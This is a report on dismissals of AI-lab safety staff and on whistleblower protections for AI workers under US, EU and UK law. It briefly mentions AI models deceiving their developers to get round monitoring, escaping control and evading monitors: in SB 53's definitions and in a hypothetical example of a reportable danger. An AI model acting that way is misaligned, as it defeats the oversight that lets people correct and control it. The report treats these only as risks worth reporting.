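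In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* summarises the Wall Street Journal's report. OpenAI said she had sexually discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false", and denied that her dismissal was linked to her objections. The two sides agree only that she opposed the plan and that OpenAI dismissed her before it took effect. The alleged discrimination had nothing to do with her safety work, so the merits of her objection don't help establish whether it happened. That would depend on personnel records and witness accounts that outsiders haven't seen.

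### The three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety group. The first version of the story didn't name them, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). Citing anonymous sources, the newspaper later identified them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". The company didn't say what the information was or who had received it.

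All three had worked closely with people outside the company. Before joining OpenAI, they started a paper on chain-of-thought monitorability (how well people can check a model by reading its written reasoning), which they wrote with researchers from across the industry. Balesni had been a founding member of Apollo Research. Wang had led a team at the UK AI Security Institute and, according to the three, coined the term "pacing" for a deliberate slowdown.

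They published their four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups on 8 October, along with posts on X. Each described a different reason for dismissal:

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak, technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach | The way he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still working out its rules for such an investigation |
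| Balesni, who worked with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable | "Speaking too much to third party safety organizations", which he took to imply leaking | Board members and executives knew about the work, he kept his managers informed, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything |
| Wang, who helped lead the work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she opened one sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes |

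Korbak and colleagues also denied leaking the story about the Astra model that The Information had published in September. They said the story had damaged their effort to get companies to agree on limits. They had also heard rumours accusing them of sharing a memo meant for the board, but said OpenAI had never raised this with them. Korbak said that after a meeting with the head of safety, a security guard took his badge and walked him out.

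OpenAI replied on 9 October. Chan reported that it called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) adds that, according to OpenAI, the three had broken its policies more than once and the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. The company also released an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

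If OpenAI is right about repeated breaches, the researchers' letter answers only part of the case against them. For example, accidentally opening one email and reporting it at once, as Wang describes, would be a very weak reason to dismiss anyone, so either OpenAI has evidence of something more or the reason was a pretext. OpenAI has published no example of the other breaches it alleges. An employer may have legal and privacy reasons for not describing a former employee's conduct in public, but it can still give the employee the details in private. Korbak says OpenAI didn't, and Balesni invited the company to write to them with any specific concerns.

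Later in October, the Journal reported how the company had investigated. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises that report, OpenAI treated The Information's article as a possible leak and looked for the source. In September its security team called the three into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outsiders it had let investigate the Hugging Face breach. It reportedly found that some of the chats were set to delete messages automatically after a certain time.

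Disappearing messages are poor evidence either way. A leaker would want them, but so would a careful person at a company that spies and hackers target. Because the messages no longer exist, neither OpenAI nor the researchers can show whether they contained secrets. Greenblatt's role in the investigation doesn't settle whether staff leaked secrets to him. OpenAI had allowed him to see records of the breach, which gave staff a reason to talk to him but no permission to tell him how Astra worked.

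OpenAI's public wording has stayed much the same since 1 October. The more specific explanations came from the three researchers and reporters' sources, and they don't match very well. They describe three different offences, involving a communication style, an email inbox and a suspected leak of model designs. OpenAI may have been looking for a reason, or each researcher may have done something different that OpenAI has declined to disclose.

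In a Fortune article, Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah accused OpenAI of promising to share information with evaluators and then firing people for allegedly doing so. They aren't neutral, since Koch and Scorah help AI whistleblowers and Turner used to work at Google DeepMind. Their accusation is also a little unfair, because a company can promise evaluators access and still want to decide what information they get. But it can then reasonably punish staff only if it has told them what they may share. OpenAI says its policies on sensitive information were "clear", while the researchers asked it to write down how staff may work with outside groups "so that no one has to guess". OpenAI could largely settle this by publishing the rules that applied in September.

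### The letter from House Democrats

Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October about three employees OpenAI had fired. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, reports that they sent 11 sets of questions and wanted answers by 13 November. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and wanted Altman to promise not to fire staff who share safety information.

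The lawmakers described the three as "apparent whistleblowers" whom OpenAI had fired "for sharing information with an outside AI safety group". The researchers dispute that premise, saying that they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company and that their contacts with safety groups were part of their work. By their own account, they dissented on some questions and collaborated as usual on the rest. The lawmakers also asked OpenAI to keep its pause on training its most capable models until independent oversight existed, though the company had announced six days earlier that it was resuming training.

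OpenAI doesn't appear to have published an answer by early December. It did answer an earlier letter from Casar, which had 23 questions and a deadline of 24 August (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). That reply came a week late, and Casar called it "insufficient" (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). The company had no legal duty to reply in either case. Casar's party was in the minority, and Stanciuc notes that only the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, could make the chief executives testify under oath.

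### Dissenters who kept their jobs

Many AI company employees have openly criticised their employer without any reported punishment. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks of Anthropic publicly agreed with much of Jacob Coxon's warning. At OpenAI, 394 employees signed the July letter on pacing AI, and others criticised the company's political spending until its president gave up part of it. Neel Nanda signed the 2024 letter on the right to warn while working at Google DeepMind.

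In 2025 OpenAI's lawyers sent subpoenas to nonprofits that had criticised the company. When some of the recipients spoke publicly about them that October, Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote on X that the company's conduct "doesn't seem great" and that he was possibly risking his whole career by saying so. He kept his job and later became the company's chief futurist.

These people based their arguments on public facts, and most were senior or spoke alongside many others. Many also had sympathetic leaders. Anthropic's chief executive agreed with most of what Coxon said, and OpenAI endorsed the July letter. A company that tolerates criticism it partly agrees with hasn't shown how it would treat criticism it considers wrong and expensive.

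Gebru, Mitchell, Aschenbrenner and the three researchers had all objected to something specific, and their employers accused all but Gebru of mishandling information. One explanation is that AI companies tolerate dissenting opinions but punish breaches of secrecy, which is roughly what OpenAI says. The other is that secrecy rules are the easiest to use against a critic.

How employees protest also affects how companies respond. In April 2024 some Google staff held sit-ins at offices in New York and California over Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Google dismissed about 50 people and said each had been involved in disrupting its workplaces, but the organisers said some had only been nearby. Thousands of Google staff had signed letters against military work without losing their jobs.

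### Why retaliation is hard to prove

A company that wants to punish a critic rarely needs to invent an offence. Suppose that 200 employees talk to outside safety groups, and that 60 per cent of them have broken a loosely written rule about such conversations. Executives are annoyed with ten of the 200, so the security team investigates those ten, finds that six broke the rule, and the company fires them. All six did break the rule, but so did about 114 of the other 190, who kept their jobs because nobody looked. The six could prove retaliation only by showing how the company treated the 114, and only the company could find that out.

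People who think their employer is hiding a danger are more likely than their colleagues to save documents or ask an outside expert for advice, so critics would break information rules more often than other staff even at a fair company. Someone who faces dismissal for ordinary misconduct also has an incentive to call it retaliation.

Timing alone proves little. It is much stronger evidence if the company tolerated the same conduct in others, skipped its usual procedure or later changed its explanation. Documents from before the dispute help most, since nobody wrote them with a lawsuit in mind. Aschenbrenner's account of his dismissal would be powerful evidence if OpenAI had put it in an email. Korbak says OpenAI gave him nothing in writing, so he has no stated reason that he could show to be false.

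Companies sometimes have good reasons to say little, since a detailed account of a leak may reveal the secret, embarrass a witness or expose the company to a defamation claim. An independent investigator would avoid most of these problems. METR declined to comment on the dismissals, and it would have been a poor choice of investigator anyway because it took part in some of the conversations.

### How vague rules deter other staff

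The three researchers wrote that if normal conduct could suddenly become a reason for dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". They have an obvious interest in saying so, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff that would test the claim, but it is plausible that such dismissals would leave other employees unsure what is allowed.

Suppose an employee with $2 million in unvested shares wants to phone an outside expert about an odd test result. The call is almost certainly allowed, but the employee thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the company will later treat it as a breach. The call therefore has an expected cost of $20,000 and no benefit to the employee. Many people would not make it, so a vague rule deters a lot of conduct the company never meant to forbid. It has little effect on a spy, who already knows that selling secrets is against the rules.

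A clear rule can be strict without having this effect. A company could, for example, ban disappearing messages for all work matters, or require staff to get approval for any technical discussion with outsiders from a named person who must answer within a day. Staff would then know what to do, and a manager who wanted to punish a critic would find it harder to claim a breach. The best argument for broad wording is that a company can't list every sensitive fact in advance, but an approval process would cover whatever the list left out.

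Unexplained dismissals make vague rules worse, because colleagues have to guess the reason for them. If OpenAI had named something specific that Korbak should not have told METR, other staff could have avoided disclosing it. Because it did not, a cautious employee will avoid everything the three dismissed employees are known to have done, including the contact with evaluators that OpenAI says it wants.

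### How often whistleblowers suffer retaliation

Estimates of the retaliation rate range from about a fifth to more than four-fifths, mostly because researchers count different people.

| Study | People counted | Share who suffered or reported retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Dyck and colleagues | Named employees who exposed large corporate frauds | 82% |
| Beri and Baker | Notable whistleblowers, 1978–2020 | 57–67% |
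| US Merit Systems Protection Board, 2010 survey | Federal employees who reported wrongdoing and thought others knew it was them | About a third |
| Brown and colleagues, 2008 | Australian public servants who reported wrongdoing | 22% |
| Ethics & Compliance Initiative, 2013 survey | American employees who reported misconduct | 21% |
| Ethics & Compliance Initiative, 2020 survey | American employees who reported misconduct | 79% |

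The two highest figures from before 2020 come from people who were already known as whistleblowers. These figures are probably much too high, because people who lose their jobs may sue or talk to the press, while a problem that a manager quietly fixes rarely becomes news.

Suppose 1,000 employees report wrongdoing and 200 of them suffer retaliation, a rate of 20 per cent. One in ten of those 200 cases becomes public, but only one in a hundred of the other 800. Researchers who study the public cases will find 20 people who suffered retaliation and eight who didn't, and report a rate of 71 per cent. They couldn't discover the mistake from those 28 cases without knowing about the other 972.

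Surveys of ordinary employees avoid this problem but have others. They usually reach only current staff, so they miss people the company has dismissed. They also record what employees believe, and an employee may blame a bad appraisal on a complaint that the manager never heard about. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American nonprofit, found a retaliation rate of 21 per cent in 2013, 44 per cent in 2017 and 79 per cent in 2020. Changes in the survey or in what people call retaliation probably explain much of the rise, since managers are unlikely to have become nearly four times as vindictive in seven years.

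The lower figures are a better guide to what happens when an AI researcher raises a worry with a manager, though the higher ones may be closer for someone who takes it outside the company. *Internal vs. External Whistleblowers*, a 1998 article by the management researchers Terry Dworkin and Melissa Baucus, compared 33 whistleblowers who had lost their jobs. Those who had gone outside the organisation tended to have better evidence and to bring about more change, but they also suffered more extensive retaliation. Because everyone in the sample had lost their job, the study can't show how often that happens to whistleblowers.

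The few dismissals at Google and OpenAI also aren't enough to calculate how often dissenters lose their jobs, because nobody outside the companies knows how many employees raised serious objections and kept theirs.

### What happens when losing a job costs less

In *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (2021), the accounting researchers Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos tested whether fear of dismissal keeps employees quiet. They studied how increases in unemployment benefits affected complaints to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal agency that inspects workplaces. American states set their own benefits and raise them at different times. Higher benefits make dismissal less costly, but they don't make any particular factory safer or more dangerous.

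Employees complained more after their state raised benefits. This is better evidence than people's own explanations for keeping quiet, because it records what they did, and legislators didn't raise benefits to get more complaints. It suggests that some workers had already seen hazards but stayed silent because they couldn't afford to lose their jobs.

Unemployment benefits would make almost no difference to an AI researcher. California has long capped them at $450 a week, usually for up to 26 weeks, for a total of $11,700. A researcher may have hundreds of times that amount in unvested shares. If the finding carries over, the equivalent measure would be to let dismissed employees keep more of their shares. OpenAI took a small step in this direction in December 2025, when it stopped making new employees wait six months for their first shares to vest. It reportedly wanted them to take risks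 in their work without worrying about losing everything, but the change also means they have less to lose if they object early on.

The comparison has limits. A worker who reports a missing guardrail can call an agency and cite a rule, and an inspector can check whether the guardrail is there. Someone who thinks a company is building superintelligence too quickly has no such agency, rule or inspection. Reducing what employees lose when they are fired might therefore lead to more resignations and posts on X without more reports that anyone can act on.

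Well-known researchers lose relatively little when a company dismisses them. Gebru founded her own research institute, Mitchell joined Hugging Face, and Aschenbrenner started an investment fund that soon managed more than $1 billion. A junior engineer on an H-1B visa, which ties a foreign worker to a sponsoring employer, generally has 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor, change immigration status or leave the United States. Letting that engineer keep some shares would help financially but would not solve the visa problem.

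## What the law protects

An American company may dismiss an at-will employee for raising a concern unless a particular law forbids it. No general federal law forbids this at private companies, so a researcher's protection depends on where they work, what job they do, what they report and whom they tell.

### California's two statutes

California's general whistleblower law, Section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, protects employees in every industry who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a breach of a federal, state or local law. They may tell a government agency, a person with authority over them, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. They may also refuse to take part in the breach. The law does not cover independent contractors. An employee who wins in court can recover damages and legal fees, and the employer may have to pay a penalty of up to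 $10,000.

This law doesn't help someone who reports a danger that is legal. SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers some of these reports at companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) protects a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include the theft of a model's weights that causes harm, a loss of control that injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

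The scope of this definition is unclear. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a broad reading would cover anyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might cover only members of a safety team who deal with catastrophic risks. LawAI expects most people whose work relates to safety to qualify, but a court may have to decide.

A covered employee may report two things:

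1. The company's work creates a catastrophic risk that puts the public in "specific and substantial danger".
2. The company has broken SB 53's own rules on transparency.

Covered employees may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

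LawAI objects that the definition apparently excludes a risk of 49 deaths, hundreds of deaths in separate incidents, and a huge cyberattack that a person directs. But a researcher who fears human extinction can easily meet the threshold for deaths, since the definition sets no minimum probability beyond "foreseeable and material". Showing that the danger is specific is much harder. The threshold mostly excludes people with more ordinary worries, such as an employee who thinks a chatbot is harming vulnerable users one at a time.

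SB 53 protects covered employees who report a catastrophic risk before anything has happened. The San Francisco Public Press reported that the law protects most warnings only after someone has been hurt, which overstates the restriction in the text. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, but those incidents define which employees are covered and what the company has to report.

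SB 53 probably helps other staff mainly through the duties it places on companies. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. All companies covered by the law must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Because breaking these rules is illegal, Section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a breach, whatever their job. For example, it protects someone who trains models, knows that managers skipped a test promised in the published framework, and tells the attorney general.

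The larger companies must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. They must update the person reporting every month and share reports and their responses with directors and officers at least once a quarter, leaving out any director or officer whom the report accuses. LawAI found two weaknesses. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to win a retaliation case if the company works out who they are. The law also doesn't forbid the company from trying to identify them. If only 30 people may use the channel, and five of them know about a particular test, the company could probably narrow an anonymous report about it to those five.

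An employee who sues under SB 53 must show that their report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished them anyway. The court can order the company to pay the employee's legal fees and can block a dismissal while the case continues. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) criticises the law for not spelling out damages or back pay and for letting companies force disputes into private arbitration. A company faces a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking its safety framework, but LawAI puts the state's penalty for retaliation at only $10,000.

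### How California narrowed SB 53

Early drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, according to the Public Press. Between 2 and 5 September 2025, days before the final votes, amendments limited the protection to covered employees. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) noted that dropping contractors left out people hired to attack or audit models, who are among the most likely to find a danger.

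The bill's sponsors described this as a compromise. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, told the Public Press that protecting too many people would increase the number who might abuse the protection. He said Encode took seriously the companies' fears of losing trade secrets and of whistleblowers dragging them into disputes. But protecting employees from retaliation doesn't make a trade secret public if they can disclose it only to the government or their own managers. The concern about trade secrets is stronger if officials leak them, or if employees wrongly think the law lets them go to the press.

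The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups had a different objection. They told the committee that California already had strong whistleblower laws, which protect people who report illegal conduct, so everyone knows which reports are covered. They said SB 53 would create a special rule for one industry, and that researchers often disagree about which experiments are risky. They were right that the bill's phrase "specific and substantial danger" leaves room for argument. But they also claimed in their letter that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects people who report dangers to public health, when it covers reports of fraud against shareholders and related offences. Without the new section, employees who reported dangers that broke no law would mostly have had no protection.

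Critics thought the legislature had given up too much. The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, and Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, had both backed an early draft. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said an employee would need "a crystal ball" to know whether a risk met the threshold. The Public Press found that federal laws for aviation, cars and railways cover contractors as well as employees and apply to any safety hazard.

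Nobody has established who asked for which change. A spokesman for the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, said the amendments came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Wiener said he couldn't recall many of the details. Anthropic supported the final bill and praised its whistleblower protections.

### Federal law already in force

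The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011, forbids anyone to impede a person from telling the SEC about a possible breach of securities law. It covers confidentiality agreements even if the company never enforces them, and it applies to private companies as well as listed ones. In 2023 the hedge fund D. E. Shaw paid $10 million after requiring departing staff, as a condition of receiving deferred pay, to declare that they hadn't complained to any government agency. Whistleblowers complained to the SEC in 2024 that OpenAI's exit agreements broke the same rule. The SEC is not known to have brought a case over that complaint.

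Staff who report to the SEC also get protection from retaliation, with double back pay if they win, and a reward of 10 to 30 per cent if their information leads to penalties above $1 million. Employees of listed companies have a separate right under Sarbanes-Oxley to report suspected shareholder fraud internally, to a federal agency or to Congress. Anthropic's staff gained that right when the company went public in November 2026. These laws help someone who complains that the company is reckless only if it has also misled investors about safety, as Frances Haugen accused Facebook of doing.

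Federal labour law protects a group better than an individual. Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 lets employees act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. Two researchers who complain jointly about a gag clause, or about punishment for raising concerns, are probably protected even if they speak to reporters. The Act excludes contractors and supervisors, and many senior researchers count as supervisors. Someone who is punished has six months to complain to the National Labor Relations Board, which can order the company to reinstate them with back pay.

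The complaint usually has to concern the employees' own working conditions. In 2004 the Board ruled against nursing-home staff who had called a state hotline about dangerous heat, because they had called on behalf of the patients. In a 1953 case, television technicians in a pay dispute handed out leaflets attacking the quality of their station's programmes. The Supreme Court upheld their dismissal because the leaflets didn't mention the dispute. So a letter from 50 researchers saying that their employer might kill everyone could easily fall outside Section 7, although a risk to the researchers' own lives is arguably a working condition. They would have a much stronger claim to protection if they also demanded the right to refuse dangerous work.

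### New York

The best protection for a model-training researcher in the United States is Section 740 of New York's Labor Law, which is not specific to AI. The New York State Senate publishes the text as *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*. The law covers employees, former employees and individual contractors who report a breach of law or anything they reasonably believe poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", whether or not the matter is part of their job. It sets no minimum number of deaths for a danger to qualify.

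Under Section 740, researchers can tell a supervisor or a public body, which includes Congress, courts, regulators and elected local councils. The law also protects people who testify at a hearing, so a researcher from a company's New York office could have appeared before the city council in October 2026 with some legal protection. Before going to a public body, researchers usually have to tell a supervisor and allow time to fix the problem. They can skip this step if the danger is imminent and serious, if they reasonably expect the company to conceal evidence, or if they reasonably believe the supervisor already knows and won't act.

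An employee has two years to sue. If they win, they can get their job back, lost pay, legal fees and, in the worst cases, punitive damages. If the claim had no basis in law or fact, the court may order them to pay the employer's legal costs.

The governor signed the final form of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It resembles SB 53 but gives companies only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The California committee described an earlier version as protecting employees and contractors who report. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has no whistleblower section, as the law firm Davis Polk also noted. Section 740 still protects people who report a company for breaking its duties under RAISE.

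### Europe and Britain

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects a wider group than any of the American laws. It covers employees, contractors, shareholders, board members, job applicants and former staff, and also colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation over a whistleblower's report. Since 2 August 2026, it has applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence.

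The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models on the EU market to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including those that arise during development. A strategy that is lawful in California may therefore break EU law if the company does too little to control its dangers. The Directive also counts conduct that defeats the purpose of EU rules as a breach, even if it doesn't violate their wording. These rules give a researcher with a general worry about recklessness much broader legal grounds for reporting it.

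Staff may report inside the company or go straight to the authorities. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. The tool accepts reports in any official EU language and lets people answer follow-up questions anonymously. The Directive also protects public disclosure if the authorities fail to act in time (normally three months) or if the employee reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger.

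If the company punishes someone who reported, it has to prove that it had another reason. Compensation varies by country because national laws set it. A researcher in California can use the AI Office's tool, but would probably struggle to enforce the Directive against an American employer. The Directive is much more useful to staff in Paris or Dublin.

Google DeepMind's London staff are better protected than their colleagues in the EU in some ways and less protected in others. The UK's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 covers a worker who reasonably believes that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show, among other things, a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to anyone's health or safety. The danger can be a future one, can be legal, and can threaten just one person. But the worker has to disclose information, and the Court of Appeal held in 2018 that this requires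 enough specific facts. "We cut this test from three weeks to three days" would probably qualify, while "our strategy is reckless" probably would not.

British law protects workers most readily when they tell their employer. A worker may also go to a regulator on an official list, but Britain has no general AI regulator to include. Disclosure to the press or an outside evaluator has to meet stricter conditions. The worker must believe the information is substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must usually have told the employer first or have reason to fear punishment. A tribunal then considers whether the choice of recipient was reasonable, which should favour an expert who can keep secrets over a newspaper. A worker dismissed for whistleblowing can bring a claim however briefly they held the job, and compensation has no upper limit.

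### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

A federal bill would extend protection to AI workers across the United States. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) that May with three Democrats and two other Republicans. It covers current and former employees and independent contractors at any company, whatever its size. They could report:

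- a breach of federal law connected with AI;
- a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI; or
- a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

They could take these reports to a manager, a regulator, a law enforcement agency or any member of Congress. Someone who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor and could go to federal court if the department hadn't decided within 180 days. The remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, and no contract could waive these rights or force the dispute into arbitration.

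The bill had not become law by early December 2026. Twenty-two groups urged the committee responsible for it to support it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, but BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, lists no action since the Senate referred the bill to that committee in May 2025. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered the best chance of a vote. A draft called the Great American AI Act has its own whistleblower provisions. Any bill that this Congress doesn't pass by early January 2027 will lapse.

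The bill's supporters want to strengthen it. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) object most strongly to the words "failure to appropriately respond". An employee would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company responded inadequately, and the company could cite almost any response in its defence. Gitau and colleagues would protect reports of the danger alone. They also want to cover outside evaluators and breaches of state AI laws, add fines of up to 1 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue, and copy a California rule that presumes retaliation when an employee is punished within 90 days of making a report.

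Their most controversial proposal is to protect people who go public when other routes have failed or the danger is imminent. They call this unprecedented in the United States, but federal employees already have similar protection. In 2003, air marshal Robert MacLean told a reporter that the government planned to take marshals off some long flights to save money. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that whistleblower law protected him. Congress could extend this principle to AI companies, although a private company can argue that its secrets, unlike the government's, are not the public's business.

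Opponents have several reasonable arguments against the bill. The California trade groups' objections to SB 53 apply more strongly here, because the federal bill has no threshold for the size of the disaster and covers any employer, including a small firm that uses AI to sort invoices. Staff could also take trade secrets to any of 535 members of Congress, some of whom leak information. An employee who expects to be dismissed for poor work might file a report first, and adding a 90-day presumption would make this more tempting. Stronger protection for people who report fraud also doesn't seem to have brought many more of them forward after 2002.

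Courts have applied the words "substantial and specific danger" to federal employees for decades, so the vagueness is less serious than it looks. They consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how bad it would be. A warning about a model that will be running next month should do well on this test. A forecast about superintelligence in 2030 would easily meet the standard for severity but perhaps not for likelihood or timing, so the bill might not protect the researchers who are most worried.

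### One researcher, four choices

Suppose a researcher in San Francisco trains models at a large frontier AI company. They believe racing to build superintelligence is reckless, but know of no law the company has broken. They consider taking their concern to the board, California's attorney general, an outside evaluator such as METR, or the public.

Telling the board is the safest choice, but the law may still not protect a researcher who does so. Under SB 53, the company would argue that someone who improves models isn't responsible for managing the risk of safety incidents. The researcher would have a better case if their job included watching for dangerous behaviour during training. Even a covered employee would need to describe a specific danger. "We are going too fast" probably isn't enough, but "this model evades our monitors, and we plan to give it internet access next month" might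 be. Section 1102.5 doesn't apply because the strategy is lawful. The researcher would have to rely mainly on the company's promise not to retaliate.

Under SB 53, the same conditions apply to a report to the attorney general. No contract can stop a researcher who meets these conditions from handing over confidential information. A researcher who reports without meeting them may have broken their confidentiality agreement, although some companies, including OpenAI, permit such reports anyway. LawAI adds that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company hasn't broken the law, so even a protected report might achieve little.

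No American law in the table protects warnings made to a private evaluator, however expert or discreet the evaluator is. A researcher is just doing their job if the company has authorised the conversation, but otherwise runs much the same legal risk as someone who calls a newspaper. A covered employee could instead approach the government's AI safety centre at the Commerce Department, which would presumably count as a federal authority.

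The law gives the least protection to researchers who speak to the public. A researcher who uses only public facts can avoid breaching confidentiality, but the company may still dismiss them. California forbids employers to control their employees' political activities, so the researcher might argue that they were campaigning for a new law. It is hard to predict whether that argument would work for someone who attacked their own employer's strategy. Many researchers resign before speaking publicly.

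| Law | Board | Attorney general or other authority | Outside evaluator | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, if the researcher is a covered employee | Yes, if the danger is specific and catastrophic | Yes, on the same condition | No | No |
| SB 53, if the researcher isn't covered | No | No | No | No |
| California's general law | No, because the strategy is lawful | No, for the same reason | No | No |
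| Federal securities law | Only if the company may have misled investors | Only federal authorities, on the same condition | No | No |
| Federal labour law | Only with colleagues, about working conditions | Same | Same | Same |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if it passes | Yes, if the danger is specific and the response inadequate | Yes for federal authorities; unclear for a state attorney general | No | No |
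| New York law, for the same job there | Probably, if the danger is specific | Yes, usually after telling a supervisor | No | No |
| EU law, for the same job there | Yes, if the strategy may breach the AI Act | Yes, to the AI Office or a national authority | No, unless it runs the company's reporting channel | Only if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent |
| British law, for the same job there | Yes, if the researcher gives specific facts | Only a regulator on the official list | Under strict conditions | Under strict conditions, and harder to justify |

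If the researcher also learns that the company skipped a test promised in its published safety framework, the company has breached SB 53. Section 1102.5 would then protect a report to the board or the attorney general, whatever the researcher's job, but still not a report to METR or the press. The researcher should see a lawyer before choosing where to report. A 2016 federal law lets people confidentially show trade secrets to a lawyer in order to report a suspected breach of the law.

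### What a statute can't do

Even under SB 53, the employee first has to connect the dismissal to the report. The company must then justify the dismissal, which helps the employee because the company holds the records. Showing the connection is hard for someone who reported anonymously, since the company can say it didn't know who had made the report. The law also allows dismissal for unrelated misconduct. If OpenAI could prove the breaches it alleged against the three researchers it dismissed in 2026, a burden of proof in the researchers' favour might not save their jobs.

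Legal cases also take much longer than building a new AI model. Teresa Chambers, the chief of the United States Park Police, lost her job after telling The Washington Post in 2003 that she had too few officers to keep parks safe. She won it back in 2011. An AI researcher who waited that long would return after the company had built several generations of models. SB 53's injunctions are the best remedy for this delay so far, because a court can order one on reasonable cause and it stays in force during an appeal. But a judge can't restore colleagues' trust in the researcher or make managers invite them to meetings.

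Immigration status is harder to protect, because a state can't grant a visa. New York treats a threat to report someone to the immigration authorities as retaliation, and an employee can sue over it. But dismissal alone can force an engineer on an H-1B visa to leave the country, since they have about 60 days to find another sponsor. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to give whistleblowers in this position permission to work for up to two years, renewable while their case continues. Whistleblowers would qualify on a credible showing of retaliation, because a victory in court would come after they had left the country.

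Lost pay is the easiest harm to repair, but the usual remedies were designed for people who are paid mostly in wages. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put the median pay of Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, with roughly half of it in shares. Suppose an engineer earns $280,000 in salary and $280,000 in shares each year, and wins a case two years after being dismissed. If the shares have kept their value, the engineer has lost $1.12 million, and a court that doubles only the back salary restores all of it. If the shares have tripled in value, the engineer has lost $2.24 million and recovers half. Courts haven't settled whether back pay includes unvested shares, and a California court has held that stock options aren't wages. The uncertainty probably deters senior staff most, because they have the most shares to lose.
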